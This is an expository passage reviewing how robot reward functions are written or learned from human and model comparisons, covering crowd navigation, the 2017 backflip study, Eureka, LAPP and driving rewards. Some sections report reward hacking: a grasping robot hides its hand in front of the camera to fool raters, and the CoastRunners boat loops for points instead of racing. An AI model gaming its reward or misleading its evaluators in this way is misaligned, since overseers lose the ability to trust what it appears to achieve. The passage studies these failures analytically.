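The method in that 2022 paper, FAPL for short, asks people to compare a robot's attempts, including bad ones. This is difficult early in training, because a robot moving at random produces clips that are all about equally senseless. To give the raters better material, the researchers steered the simulated robot to its goal by keyboard 500 times. They also let it explore for 3,000 episodes with a temporary reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already been in.

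Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, then compared 1,500 pairs of segments, each 35 steps long. The demonstrations went into the same pool as everything else, so raters could prefer something the robot had found by itself to a clumsy demonstration. The program picked the pairs whose outcomes the reward model predicted with the least confidence, since answers it could already predict would improve it little. Whenever the reward model changed, it rescored all stored experience so that the policy wouldn't keep learning from outdated scores.

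The researchers tested the trained robot in a simulated space of 22 by 20 m with 5, 10 or 15 pedestrians, using 500 new scenarios for each crowd size. They compared it with SARL, which they trained on the standard crowd reward, and with a version of their method that used the comparisons but neither the demonstrations nor the exploration. Discomfort frequency is the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of somebody.

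| Method | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, hand-written reward | 0.137 | 0.172 | 0.251 |
| Comparisons only | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| FAPL | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.048 |

With 15 people, SARL took 38.7 seconds on average to reach the goal and FAPL took 34.1, so FAPL didn't keep its distance by waiting for people to leave. The time spent too close to somebody works out to roughly 9.7 seconds per crossing for SARL and 1.6 for FAPL.

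The comparison favours FAPL in at least one way, because the test counted every pass closer than 0.3 m, while SARL's training penalised only those closer than 0.2 m. Some of the gap surely comes from this mismatch, but nobody can tell how much, since the paper gives no figures for a 0.2 m margin and no results for a SARL robot trained with a 0.3 m penalty. The mismatch is weak evidence that a hand-written reward missed what people wanted, because the 0.3 m came from earlier literature rather than from the raters. A designer could also fix it by changing one number in a formula, which is much easier than collecting 1,500 judgements.

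The sensors may have mattered too. Earlier work in this line assumed that the robot could see all around it and measure how fast people were moving. The robot in the FAPL paper had a 90-degree view and no data on pedestrian speeds, which is more realistic, but the older methods were not designed for it.

Most of the improvement came from people's judgements. The comparisons-only version achieved about nine tenths of FAPL's reduction in discomfort at every crowd size, and it reached the goal slightly faster than FAPL. The demonstrations and the exploration mainly sped up training and raised the success rate in the densest crowd. However, the mismatched margins make the comparisons-only version's results look better than they should, as they do FAPL's.

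The simulated pedestrians ignored the robot so that it would not learn to push people aside. They therefore never braked or swerved because of it, although having to do so is most of what makes a darting robot unpleasant.

The researchers accepted that distance was too narrow a measure of polite behaviour, so they ran a trial with a real robot. Ten participants, with an average age of about 22, walked around it in an open space without knowing which policy controlled it. They rated it from 1 to 5 for comfort and naturalness. Those who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL clearly higher than SARL on both. Those who stayed farther away had little interaction with the robot and gave every policy a middling score for comfort. One participant liked that FAPL "turned left to give me enough space" before they came close. Another said that SARL kept stopping abruptly,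 which made them nervous.

A hardware safeguard, rather than SARL itself, may have caused some of that stopping. The researchers made the robot halt whenever a policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees, so a policy that made sharp turns would have seemed to stop abruptly and often. FAPL still deserves credit for commanding fewer such turns, but participants were rating the policy and the safeguard together. Ten participants are also too few to support firm conclusions. Still, the remark about turning left early describes the kind of behaviour that the standard crowd reward can't score.

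### When a rule does the judging

FAPL and SARL differ in their learning algorithms as well as their rewards, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. *SPLC*, published in July 2026, comes closer to doing so. The researchers collected half a million steps from a mediocre simulated robot, which reached its goal 76.2% of the time, and trained new policies on that fixed record alone. They used three standard algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), each with rewards from several sources. The robot reached its goal in the following shares of 500 test cases.

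| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Learned from people's labels | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Learned from a rule's labels | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The hand-written reward here comes from a newer family of rewards that, unlike the standard crowd reward, also gives the robot credit for getting nearer to its goal. With IQL, the source of the reward hardly mattered. The gap between 93.2% and 94.6% is seven test cases out of 500, which could easily be chance. With CQL, the robot with the hand-written reward collided in 63.6% of cases. Since the same reward had worked well with IQL, the formula alone can't explain this failure, which came from combining it with CQL.

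People's labels therefore did better than the hand-written reward with CQL, equally well with IQL and worse with TD3BC. The researchers attribute this weak result to the annotators' subjectivity. But the TD3BC robot trained on people's labels collided in only 7.0% of cases, slightly less than the 7.4% for the one trained on the rule's labels. Its main failure was running out of time, which happened in 30.8% of cases. A robot that takes too long isn't much use, but that is a different fault from running into people, and the test didn't measure what the people around it would have preferred.

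The paper also doesn't describe who these annotators were or what question they answered, so it is hard to know what they were judging. For this baseline it cites *NaviSTAR* (2023), which combined preference learning with a more elaborate network. *NaviSTAR* represents a crowd as a graph whose nodes are the robot and the people, and whose links represent how they affect one another across space and time. An architecture like this should help with darting, which depends on how two paths develop and can't be seen in a single snapshot. But no network can make up for annotators who labelled carelessly or answered a different question from the one intended.

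The best-performing reward in the table involved no human judgement of individual clips. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of segments using three criteria that the researchers had written:

- If only one segment contains a collision, the other one wins, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1.
- Otherwise, the segment that made more progress towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7 to 0.3.
- The share of time spent in a danger zone around a pedestrian shifts that second label slightly.

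The size of the shift is

$$\alpha = 0.1 \tanh\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ measure the two segments' exposure to risk, and the denominator is the range of exposure in the dataset. The fraction can't exceed 1, and $\tanh 1$ is about 0.76, so the shift is never larger than about 0.076.

The robot might dart through a gap in one segment, staying in the danger zone the whole time without hitting anyone, and wait for the walker to pass in another. The dart makes more progress, so it starts with 0.7. Its exposure to risk lowers this to no less than 0.62, so the dart still wins. A dart that stays just outside the danger zone keeps the full 0.7. Risk can decide a pair only when both segments make exactly the same progress, which will hardly ever happen with measured distances.

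Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two totals, 0.7 to a gap of 0.85, and 0.62 to a gap of 0.5. The reward model therefore learns to penalise danger, but the largest penalty is less than half the reward for progress. A person who disliked being cut off would have labelled the pair the other way round.

*SPLC* presents its criteria as a way to quantify broad social norms and avoid writing a reward by hand. But the designers still chose what counts, in what order and by how much, and wrote those choices into the labelling rule instead of the reward. The features and thresholds can be wrong in the same ways as those in a hand-written reward, and they are a little harder to check.

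The rule's labels probably did well partly because its criteria resemble the test, which counted collisions, time-outs and travel time. A reward trained to favour collision-free progress should produce it, and people who cared about anything else would have been at a disadvantage. It probably also helped that a network trained on comparisons gives some reward at every moment, which can be easier for an algorithm to learn from. The researchers' explanation of TD3BC supports this, since they say the hand-written reward didn't make the differences between good and bad behaviour large enough. If so, comparisons help by turning a rough ranking into a smooth reward, whether a person or a rule supplies the ranking, but they don't give the robot any judgement that its designers were unable to write down.

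### Five questions about a camera image

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, still used human judgements, but simpler ones than comparisons. Annotators viewed footage from the robot's camera, recorded while a person steered it, and answered five yes-or-no questions: could the robot turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and was it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally? Annotators labelled about 107,000 frames from existing recordings, and could carry an answer forward until the scene changed. Because those recordings showed almost only successes, the researchers added another 33,000 frames, mostly from short drives that would have ended badly if continued.

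A formula turned the answers into a ranking of 25 possible movements. The movement that the human driver chose came top, and the others ranked lower the more they differed from it, with a steeper drop in directions that the annotator had ruled out. If the annotator reported danger, a slower movement with a sharp turn usually took the top place instead. The reward model learned from these rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole lists:

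$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j} + e^{r_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{r_n}},$$

where $r_j$ is the score of the movement in place $j$. The formula picks the top item from the full list, then the next from whatever is left, and so on. With two items it is the Bradley–Terry formula again. A single ranking of 25 movements replaces 300 separate pairs.

Human judgement enters the training only in a restricted form. The four questions about movement concern what the robot could do, so an annotator might well answer that it could speed up past a pedestrian even when doing so would be rude. The question about danger is more open, because "suboptimal" can cover anything the annotator dislikes, including a sudden dart. The designers replaced only the obstacle term with the learned reward and kept the hand-written terms for distance to the goal and heading.

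They drove a real robot through a pedestrian crossing, a dimly lit pavement and a hallway with glass walls, ten times each. With IQL as the learning algorithm, the learned reward got the robot to its goal 8, 9 and 8 times. A fully hand-written reward, with terms for the goal, heading, obstacles and smoothness, did so 5, 1 and 0 times.

However, a classical planner with no learning scored 8 and 10 in the two outdoor scenes, at least as good as the learned reward, and 0 in the hallway, where its laser scanner couldn't detect the glass. The hand-written reward also measured obstacles with a laser scanner, so the learned reward's large advantage in the hallway may come as much from using a camera as from using human judgement.

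The researchers also measured how far the robot's path strayed from a human operator's, and found that adding the learned reward to the classical planner had mixed effects. At the crossing the distance fell from 1.68 m to 0.89 m, because the robot now used the crosswalk. On the dim pavement it rose from 0.68 m to 1.57 m. Seneviratne and colleagues observed that the robot was keeping further from pedestrians there, which worsens its score even if the pedestrians preferred it. They also report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once it was out of the camera's view. If the obstacle is a walker, the robot darts towards them, and a reward computed from the current image cannot penalise that.

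### Asking people only for the weights

Designers can also write the terms themselves and leave the weights to other people. In *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020) did this for a robot delivering drinks in a café. They left seven numbers open, including the robot's top speed, the shortest acceptable time to a collision with someone, and the penalty for going below that time. They trained a single policy across many random settings of these numbers, so it could switch between settings without retraining. Five people then made 100 comparisons between settings.

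The setting the participants arrived at had a time limit of 3.53 seconds and a penalty of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. So they wanted the robot to be about as cautious as the designers had allowed. They preferred this setting to random ones in 27 of 30 further comparisons in simulation and 28 of 30 with videos of a real robot in a café.

This needed far fewer judgements than FAPL because the comparisons had to set only seven numbers rather than an entire network. But random settings are easy to beat, and the five people who judged the final result had also tuned it. Participants also found speed and closeness hard to judge in the simulator, so the researchers showed them numbers alongside the clips, including some taken from the written terms. The real-robot videos did not show these numbers, which makes the 28 out of 30 more convincing. Even so, the comparisons could only adjust what the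 designers had put in. There was no term for passing in front of someone, so participants who objected to it could only ask for a slower robot or a longer time limit.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also learn weights for written features, but focus on choosing which comparisons to show. Their program keeps a range of weights that fit the answers so far. It picks several very different sets of weights from that range, plans the best path under each, and shows the person the pair of paths whose comparison would narrow the range most. It also alters the scene to learn about more features. For example, comparing routes over grass and asphalt can't reveal what a delivery robot's owner thinks of gravel, so the program generates the same streets with other surfaces and has the owner compare routes over those.

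In a study with 25 people, each of whom answered six questions per task, the weights the program learned for a delivery route had a median correlation of 0.78 with the correct ones. A more conventional method, which showed paths from its current best guess in a fixed scene, reached 0.38. There were correct weights to compare against because the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads. The experiment included no pedestrians, and it tested only whether the program could recover a preference that someone had already put into words, which is easier than recovering one that nobody has.

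Altering the scene would still be useful in a crowd. Ordinary recordings rarely show a child running across the hall, for instance. A program that could add one, and show the robot darting ahead in one version and waiting in the other, would learn more from that pair than from dozens of uneventful crossings.

### Nobody counted the darts

None of these studies measured how often a robot cut in front of somebody. *FAPL* came closest, by asking people who had walked near the robot how comfortable they were. Choi and colleagues asked viewers for an overall preference, which would reflect any darting they noticed. Kathuria and colleagues recorded how much time the simulated person lost, a fair measure of inconvenience at a doorway. *SPLC* recorded only collisions, time-outs and travel times, and *HALO* recorded only arrivals and the shape of the path.

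Counting the robot's darts automatically would need another written formula, perhaps one that looks for walkers who slow down as the robot crosses ahead of them. That formula would miscount whenever someone slowed down to check their phone. It would be simpler to show clips of crossings to people who had no part in the training and ask whether the robot had darted. The results of Agrawal and colleagues suggest that these viewers would also need to see the crossings from the walkers' viewpoint.

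## A simulated backflip and other movements without a formula

The work on crowd robots that learned from comparisons builds on a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is a simpler case than a station hall because it involves nobody else and a person can judge it in a couple of seconds. This makes it easier to see how well people's judgements can replace a formula.

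### Nine hundred comparisons

The robot, called Hopper, is a simulated single leg with three joints. It began by moving at random. The policy trained while a person was still comparing clips of its movement, each about a second and a half long, so the reward kept changing as new answers came in.

A robot moving at random won't do a backflip, but it will sometimes topple backwards, and a person who prefers those clips gives the policy an initial signal to learn from. The researchers drew a quarter of the comparisons from this random phase and then asked for them less and less often, so that the rate had halved after two million training steps. They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. The program then picked the pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed most, from a pool about ten times larger than the person would see.

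After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy had by then practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The person had watched roughly 45 minutes of it.

With the same settings, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with a front leg and a back leg, to move forward on one leg. They also trained a car in the Atari racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars, although the game awards points for overtaking them. After about 1,300 comparisons, the car stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of scenery disrupted this behaviour.

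Keeping level with other cars is easy to describe but was hard to write as a formula, because the reward model had only small screen images to work from and a hand-written rule would first have had to find the cars in them. Even the one-line instruction for raters has a loophole, since it also accepts having no other cars around, which a car could achieve by hanging back on an empty stretch of road.

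The researchers supplied the comparisons for all three behaviours themselves. They knew how the method worked and what would help it, so these results don't show that someone without that knowledge could teach a backflip in an hour.

### The backflip reward that took two hours

The researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which took them two hours. OpenAI published the code, and it amounts to

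$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,s),$$

where $b$ is how fast the body rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ measures how hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and $s$ is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

Adding up $b$ over time gives the total angle turned, so every full turn earns the same basic amount however it looks. Suppose the robot's body averages 1.4 m off the ground during a high, tidy flip and 0.8 m during a low scramble. Leaving out the two smallest terms, the multipliers are 1.42 and 1.24. The tidy flip earns about 15% more per turn, so a robot that scrambles through each turn about 15% faster earns as much per second. The formula has no term for landing upright. A robot that falls over has to get up before it can turn again, so the formula indirectly rewards landing, but only well enough to take off again.

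The robot did flip with this reward, and OpenAI claims only that the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons. The researchers who made that judgement had built the comparison method, and their evidence is two short animations. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect a less elegant flip, because it ignores how the leg moves through the air and whether the robot wobbles on landing. A person choosing between two clips takes both into account without having to name them.

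### Tasks that already had a score

Most behaviours that people can't write down have no independent measure of success, so Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on standard tasks that come with a reward. They hid the reward from the learner, trained the learner on comparisons, and then used the reward to score the result.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, a learner trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons, it performed slightly better. The labels for those 1,400 came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward, so this result is evidence about the learning method but not about human judgement. The researchers think the learned reward helped because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes shortly before success.

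They collected 700 human comparisons for each task as well. Depending on the task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful as the program's to about equally useful. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the program. They had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guided the learner well. The hand-written reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

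A learned reward can also miss things that a hand-written one includes. The original robotics rewards penalised large motor forces, but the researchers removed that penalty because people can't see forces in a video. Raters could therefore approve movements that wear out a robot's motors.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Enduro, a learner exploring at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers that overtaking earns points. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their answers beat the same algorithm trained on the game's score. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short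 clips of this game are confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) names Breakout as another failure, though the paper describes substantial improvement in that game when the program supplied the labels.

### What happens when the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with the program supplying the labels. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varies widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Showing single frames instead of clips made each answer much less useful. On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

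Collecting all the comparisons at the start made the results much worse. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so the ball went back and forth indefinitely.

Suppose the reward model learned from the early clips that losing a point is worth −1, but not that winning one is worth anything. An endless rally then scores zero, the best available result, and trying to win only risks losing a point. A person who compared a few seconds of these rallies with a winning shot would choose the winning shot, and the reward model would learn from that choice, but by then nobody was comparing clips. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model can overestimate the value of situations it has received no feedback on, which attracts the policy to them.

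### A hand in front of the camera and a boat in a lagoon

Continuing to ask people for feedback doesn't help if they misjudge what they see. In one of the team's experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved, so training did not correct the behaviour. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

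A hand-written reward would probably have penalised this, because the simulator has the exact positions of the hand and the object, and a term for the distance between them would have been large throughout. The raters knew what a grasp looks like, but they were watching a flat picture. People who see only part of a situation cause problems in other kinds of training too.

The opposite mistake had occurred a few months earlier in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score to train an agent to steer a boat because they assumed a good score would mean a good race.

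The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never had to finish the course. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Anyone watching the boat would see that it isn't racing. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this, which is plausible, but its post includes no experiment to test the idea. The result would also depend on what raters thought they were judging. In the 2017 Atari experiments, raters received a line or so about good play in each game. If the line for CoastRunners had been "hit as many targets as you can", careful raters would have preferred the boat that circled in the lagoon.

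### A backflip in five written stages

The 2017 paper says it is unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for the novel behaviours. For the backflip, the researchers' own formula is already evidence against this, and in 2024 Kim, Kwon and colleagues at Seoul National University wrote a much more demanding one. In *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, they divided the backflip into stages and wrote separate rewards for each. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then had a real one perform the movement.

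| Stage | Height of the body | Movement | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Close to 0.35 m | Keep still | Upright |
| Sit | Close to 0.2 m | Keep still | Upright |
| Jump | High, up to 0.5 m | Rotate backwards | No sideways tilt |
| Air | High, up to 0.5 m | Rotate backwards | No sideways tilt |
| Land | Close to 0.35 m | Keep still | Upright |

Every stage also has a penalty for motor effort and one for moving the joints away from their normal positions, which is meant to make the motion look natural. Limits on body contact with the ground and on the position, speed and force of the joints apply throughout. Another limit stops the back feet from leaving the ground before the front ones. Simple rules determine when the robot changes stage. For instance, it starts its jump when its body drops below 0.25 m and enters the landing stage when a foot touches down.

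Dividing the task into stages helps because a robot doing a backflip must rotate in the air and stop rotating to land, so no single weight on rotation can be right for both. Kim and colleagues also needed a new training algorithm, which rescales the rewards in each stage so that none dominates the others. The established algorithms they tried did not complete the tasks.

With enough patience, experts can write a formula for a backflip, because its stages always happen in the same order and the robot's own sensors measure nearly everything that matters. Neither is true of crossing a station hall. The weakest part of the backflip formula is the style term, because keeping the joints near their normal positions only roughly approximates graceful movement.

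### Reward code written by a language model

Much of the work of writing a reward function is trial and error, and a program can do some of it. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write the reward code. They gave it a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the robot can measure. GPT-4 then wrote 16 different reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each.

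A fitness function, a separate formula for success at the task, scored the resulting policies. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a summary of how each of its terms had changed during training. If a term had stayed flat, for example, the model might rescale or replace it. It wrote 16 new versions, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers repeated the whole search five times per task, so each task used up to 400 reward functions.

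They tested this on 29 simulated tasks, including walking, opening doors and passing objects between robot hands, and compared the results with those from rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. The researchers report that *Eureka* outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the detailed results show *Eureka* matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. The result is impressive either way, especially as the researchers used training settings that others had tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

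*Eureka* also produced the first simulated hand that could spin a pen between its fingers. Pen spinning is hard to learn but easy to specify, because the researchers could describe each trick as a sequence of positions and have a program check whether the pen had passed through them. The difficulty had been finding a reward that guided the hand towards those positions.

Ma and colleagues found that *Eureka* could improve even poor human-written rewards. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. This may well be true of pushing a block or turning a cup. On tasks like these, a language model can combine the quantities, because the fitness function measures whether it has succeeded.

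The method still needs someone to write the fitness function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and give "running in a stable gait" as an example of something hard to specify mathematically. For their simulated humanoid, the fitness function was simply its forward speed. To get a better-looking run, they replaced the automatic summaries with comments from a person who watched the robot. The *Eureka* project page lists the comments in order:

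- The robot moves by squatting and jumping, and should run.
- Its legs now alternate, but it waddles like a duck with its body very low.
- It now hops along on one foot.
- The latest code has lost the earlier penalty for a low body, which should go back in.

This is the station-hall problem again, with a language model writing the fixes. Anyone who sees hopping on one foot can object that it isn't running, even though nobody would think to rule it out in advance. The last comment differs because the person had to read the code to make it.

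Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared a video of the resulting robot with one of the robot trained for speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. They all saw the same two videos, so this is good evidence about those two robots but doesn't tell us much about the method in general.

The final code also contains a mistake that isn't noted in the comments. One line is meant to penalise a robot for having its feet off the ground, but it adds up the count over all the robots in the simulation and subtracts the total from each one's reward. A robot that jumps therefore loses no more reward than one that doesn't. The penalty would have been wrong even without the bug, since runners do have both feet off the ground at times. The advantage of written rewards is that anyone who knows the programming language can find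 such mistakes quickly, but evidently that doesn't guarantee that somebody will.

### Searching with better feedback

Later systems have changed what information the language model gets from each attempt. In *RDA* (2026), a GPT-5 agent examines the robot's behaviour visually to work out what went wrong, whereas the version of *Eureka* it is compared with receives only the average, lowest and highest value of each reward term. Those values might look normal even if the robot walks like a duck. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate rewards as a tree and searches through its branches. One of the methods it is compared with, Revolve, normally uses human feedback, but the researchers used feedback from the simulator instead to keep the comparison fully automatic.

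Models are also starting to write the fitness function. In a baseline for *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds the task environment and the evaluator before writing rewards. It tries only two candidates in each of two rounds, far fewer than the original *Eureka*. A person no longer has to define success, but if the evaluator omits something, it will pass any reward that omits it too.

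Other researchers have dropped the fitness function and gone back to comparisons. The survey *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a 2025 system that trains several drivers for a racing game, using reward components written by a language model. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes clips of two drivers at a time, and a language model picks the better driver. The Bradley–Terry formula combines these choices to find an overall winner. A person comments on that winner before the next round, so they have to watch one driver instead of comparing hundreds of clips.

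### Letting a model do the comparing

A language model can also replace the rater in the 2017 method. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues gave the small, cheap model GPT-4o mini pairs of movements recorded as numbers, such as the robot's speed, tilt and height and which feet were touching the ground. The prompt described the wanted behaviour and listed criteria, much like the rubrics models use to grade text. The model also had to decide what mattered most at each stage of training, so standing up might count for a lot at first and little later. A full training run cost about three dollars.

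One task was a backflip by a simulated four-legged robot. When trained with the model's comparisons, the robot completed the full 360° turn. It rotated by at most 49.0° on average with an ordinary hand-written reward, and by 52.8° with a reward from *Eureka*.

Jian and colleagues overstate the case when they describe this backflip as previously infeasible with human-designed rewards, because Kim and colleagues had already done one on a real robot. Their paper, *LAPP*, cites that work and fairly objects that defining the stages takes a lot of expert knowledge, but *LAPP* also relied on some preparation by experts. The researchers first trained the robot to jump, then started it in mid-air, and made it lighter during training. They also kept the hand-written backflip reward and added the one learned from comparisons to it. The comparisons still clearly contributed something, because the two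 competing methods had the same preparation.

The choice of comparisons also mattered. When the reward model learned from a sample of the whole training history instead of recent attempts, the robot rotated by only 39.6°, less than with no comparisons. When the reward model could use only the present moment, the robot rotated by 57.2°.

*LAPP* did well at controlling how a robot walks, too. Asked for quick steps, the robot took 4.54 per second, compared with 3.06 for *Eureka*. Jian and colleagues present such gaits as difficult to specify through a reward, and yet they measure one of them, bounding, with a short formula:

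$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(|FL_t - FR_t| + |RL_t - RR_t|\big).$$

Each letter pair stands for a foot (front left, front right, rear left, rear right) and equals 1 when that foot is on the ground and 0 when it isn't. In a perfect bound, the front feet land together and so do the rear feet, so the error is zero.

Someone could have used this formula as a reward, but a robot standing still also has an error of zero. Adding a reward for speed would rule that out, but a robot hopping on all four feet at once would still score perfectly. The formula is a good measure for robots that are already trying to bound, but it would need several more conditions to be safe to optimise.

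Models that compare images can judge things missing from a list of numbers. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri (2026) had a vision-language model rank several outcomes at a time. Katkuri then fitted the reward with the Plackett–Luce formula, which *HALO* also used for its 25 movements. The abstract describes the results as competitive.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model compares pairs of images against a written goal, and the learned score serves as a potential. This is a standard way of giving a learner hints. If $\Phi$ is the potential, moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns a bonus of

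$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. The robot gains by moving to a better-looking state and loses the gain if it goes back, so it can't collect the bonus by going round in circles. With a fixed potential, the bonus never changes which policy is best. A model that misjudges some images may slow the robot down but can't give it the wrong goal. It can't correct a wrong goal either, so the CoastRunners boat, given such a bonus on top of its points, would still do best in the lagoon.

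How much any of this helps depends on how accurately the models judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. The models rated each robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5, rather than comparing videos. None did well across all tasks. In separate simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The tests used models available at the start of 2026, and newer ones may be better.

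Part of the difficulty was that most robot recordings show a task going well, which left few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues made examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not followed. A fairly small model trained on these examples rated short tasks more accurately than much larger general models. Real robots trained with its ratings as rewards succeeded more often than those trained with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than those trained with rewards from people.

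## Driving in traffic: rewards written by experts

The designer of a driving reward has to decide how much weight to give to reaching the destination, obeying the law, keeping passengers comfortable and avoiding hitting anybody. Driving should still suit a hand-written reward better than crossing a station hall does, because roads have lanes, signals and a legal code, and specialists write driving rewards and publish them for other specialists to read.

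In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward and the settings that go with it, so Knox's team wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. The team also set out eight checks for faults in a reward.

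| Check | Example in driving |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a method instead of a result? | A penalty for every lane change |
| Does it rank outcomes differently from people? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people do? | Driving scores higher than staying parked even if crashes are frequent |
| Does it have a loophole? | The car circles to collect the same progress points again |
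| Does it leave something out? | No term for passengers' comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Collision and repair terms both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | They changed the weights until the car drove well |
| Is its description incomplete? | The paper doesn't give the length of a time step |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault, while the last four are warnings.

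Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Designers add these terms as hints for the learner, but a hint can be wrong in a situation they didn't have in mind. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. A bonus based on a fixed potential avoids this problem, but none of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used hints discussed any such safeguard. In one of them, a car in a racing game kept to the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, and its designers acknowledged that this was partly why it didn't take the best line.

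Knox and colleagues checked how the reward functions ranked three outcomes: a trip that reaches its destination, a car that stays parked, and a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers could estimate total reward for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

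One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other teams also used. This reward gives one point for each metre of progress and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, the same amount it gives for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. They calculate that on a 1 km route, arriving scores 1,003, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores zero.

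A car trained on this reward still has a reason not to crash, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining 500 m. The reward can therefore favour good driving over bad driving. It fails when the right decision is not to set off at all, as in thick fog. (Another of the seven was for the racing game, where, as the researchers acknowledge, real-world safety standards don't apply.)

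### A crash on every sixth crossing

Two rewards ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of a crash each of them would accept. If a car completes its trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying put are worth the same when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that outcome.

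Isele and colleagues published one of the two rewards in 2018, for crossing a road junction. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side and takes off 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gets across in 4 seconds | $1 - 20 \times 0.01$ | 0.8 |
| Stays put until the 20-second limit | $-100 \times 0.01$ | −1 |
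| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | $-10 - 10 \times 0.01$ | −10.1 |

Solving for $p$ gives $9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than staying put if fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car makes about five successful crossings for each failed one. A crossing is about 20 m long, so the car drives about 0.11 km per crash.

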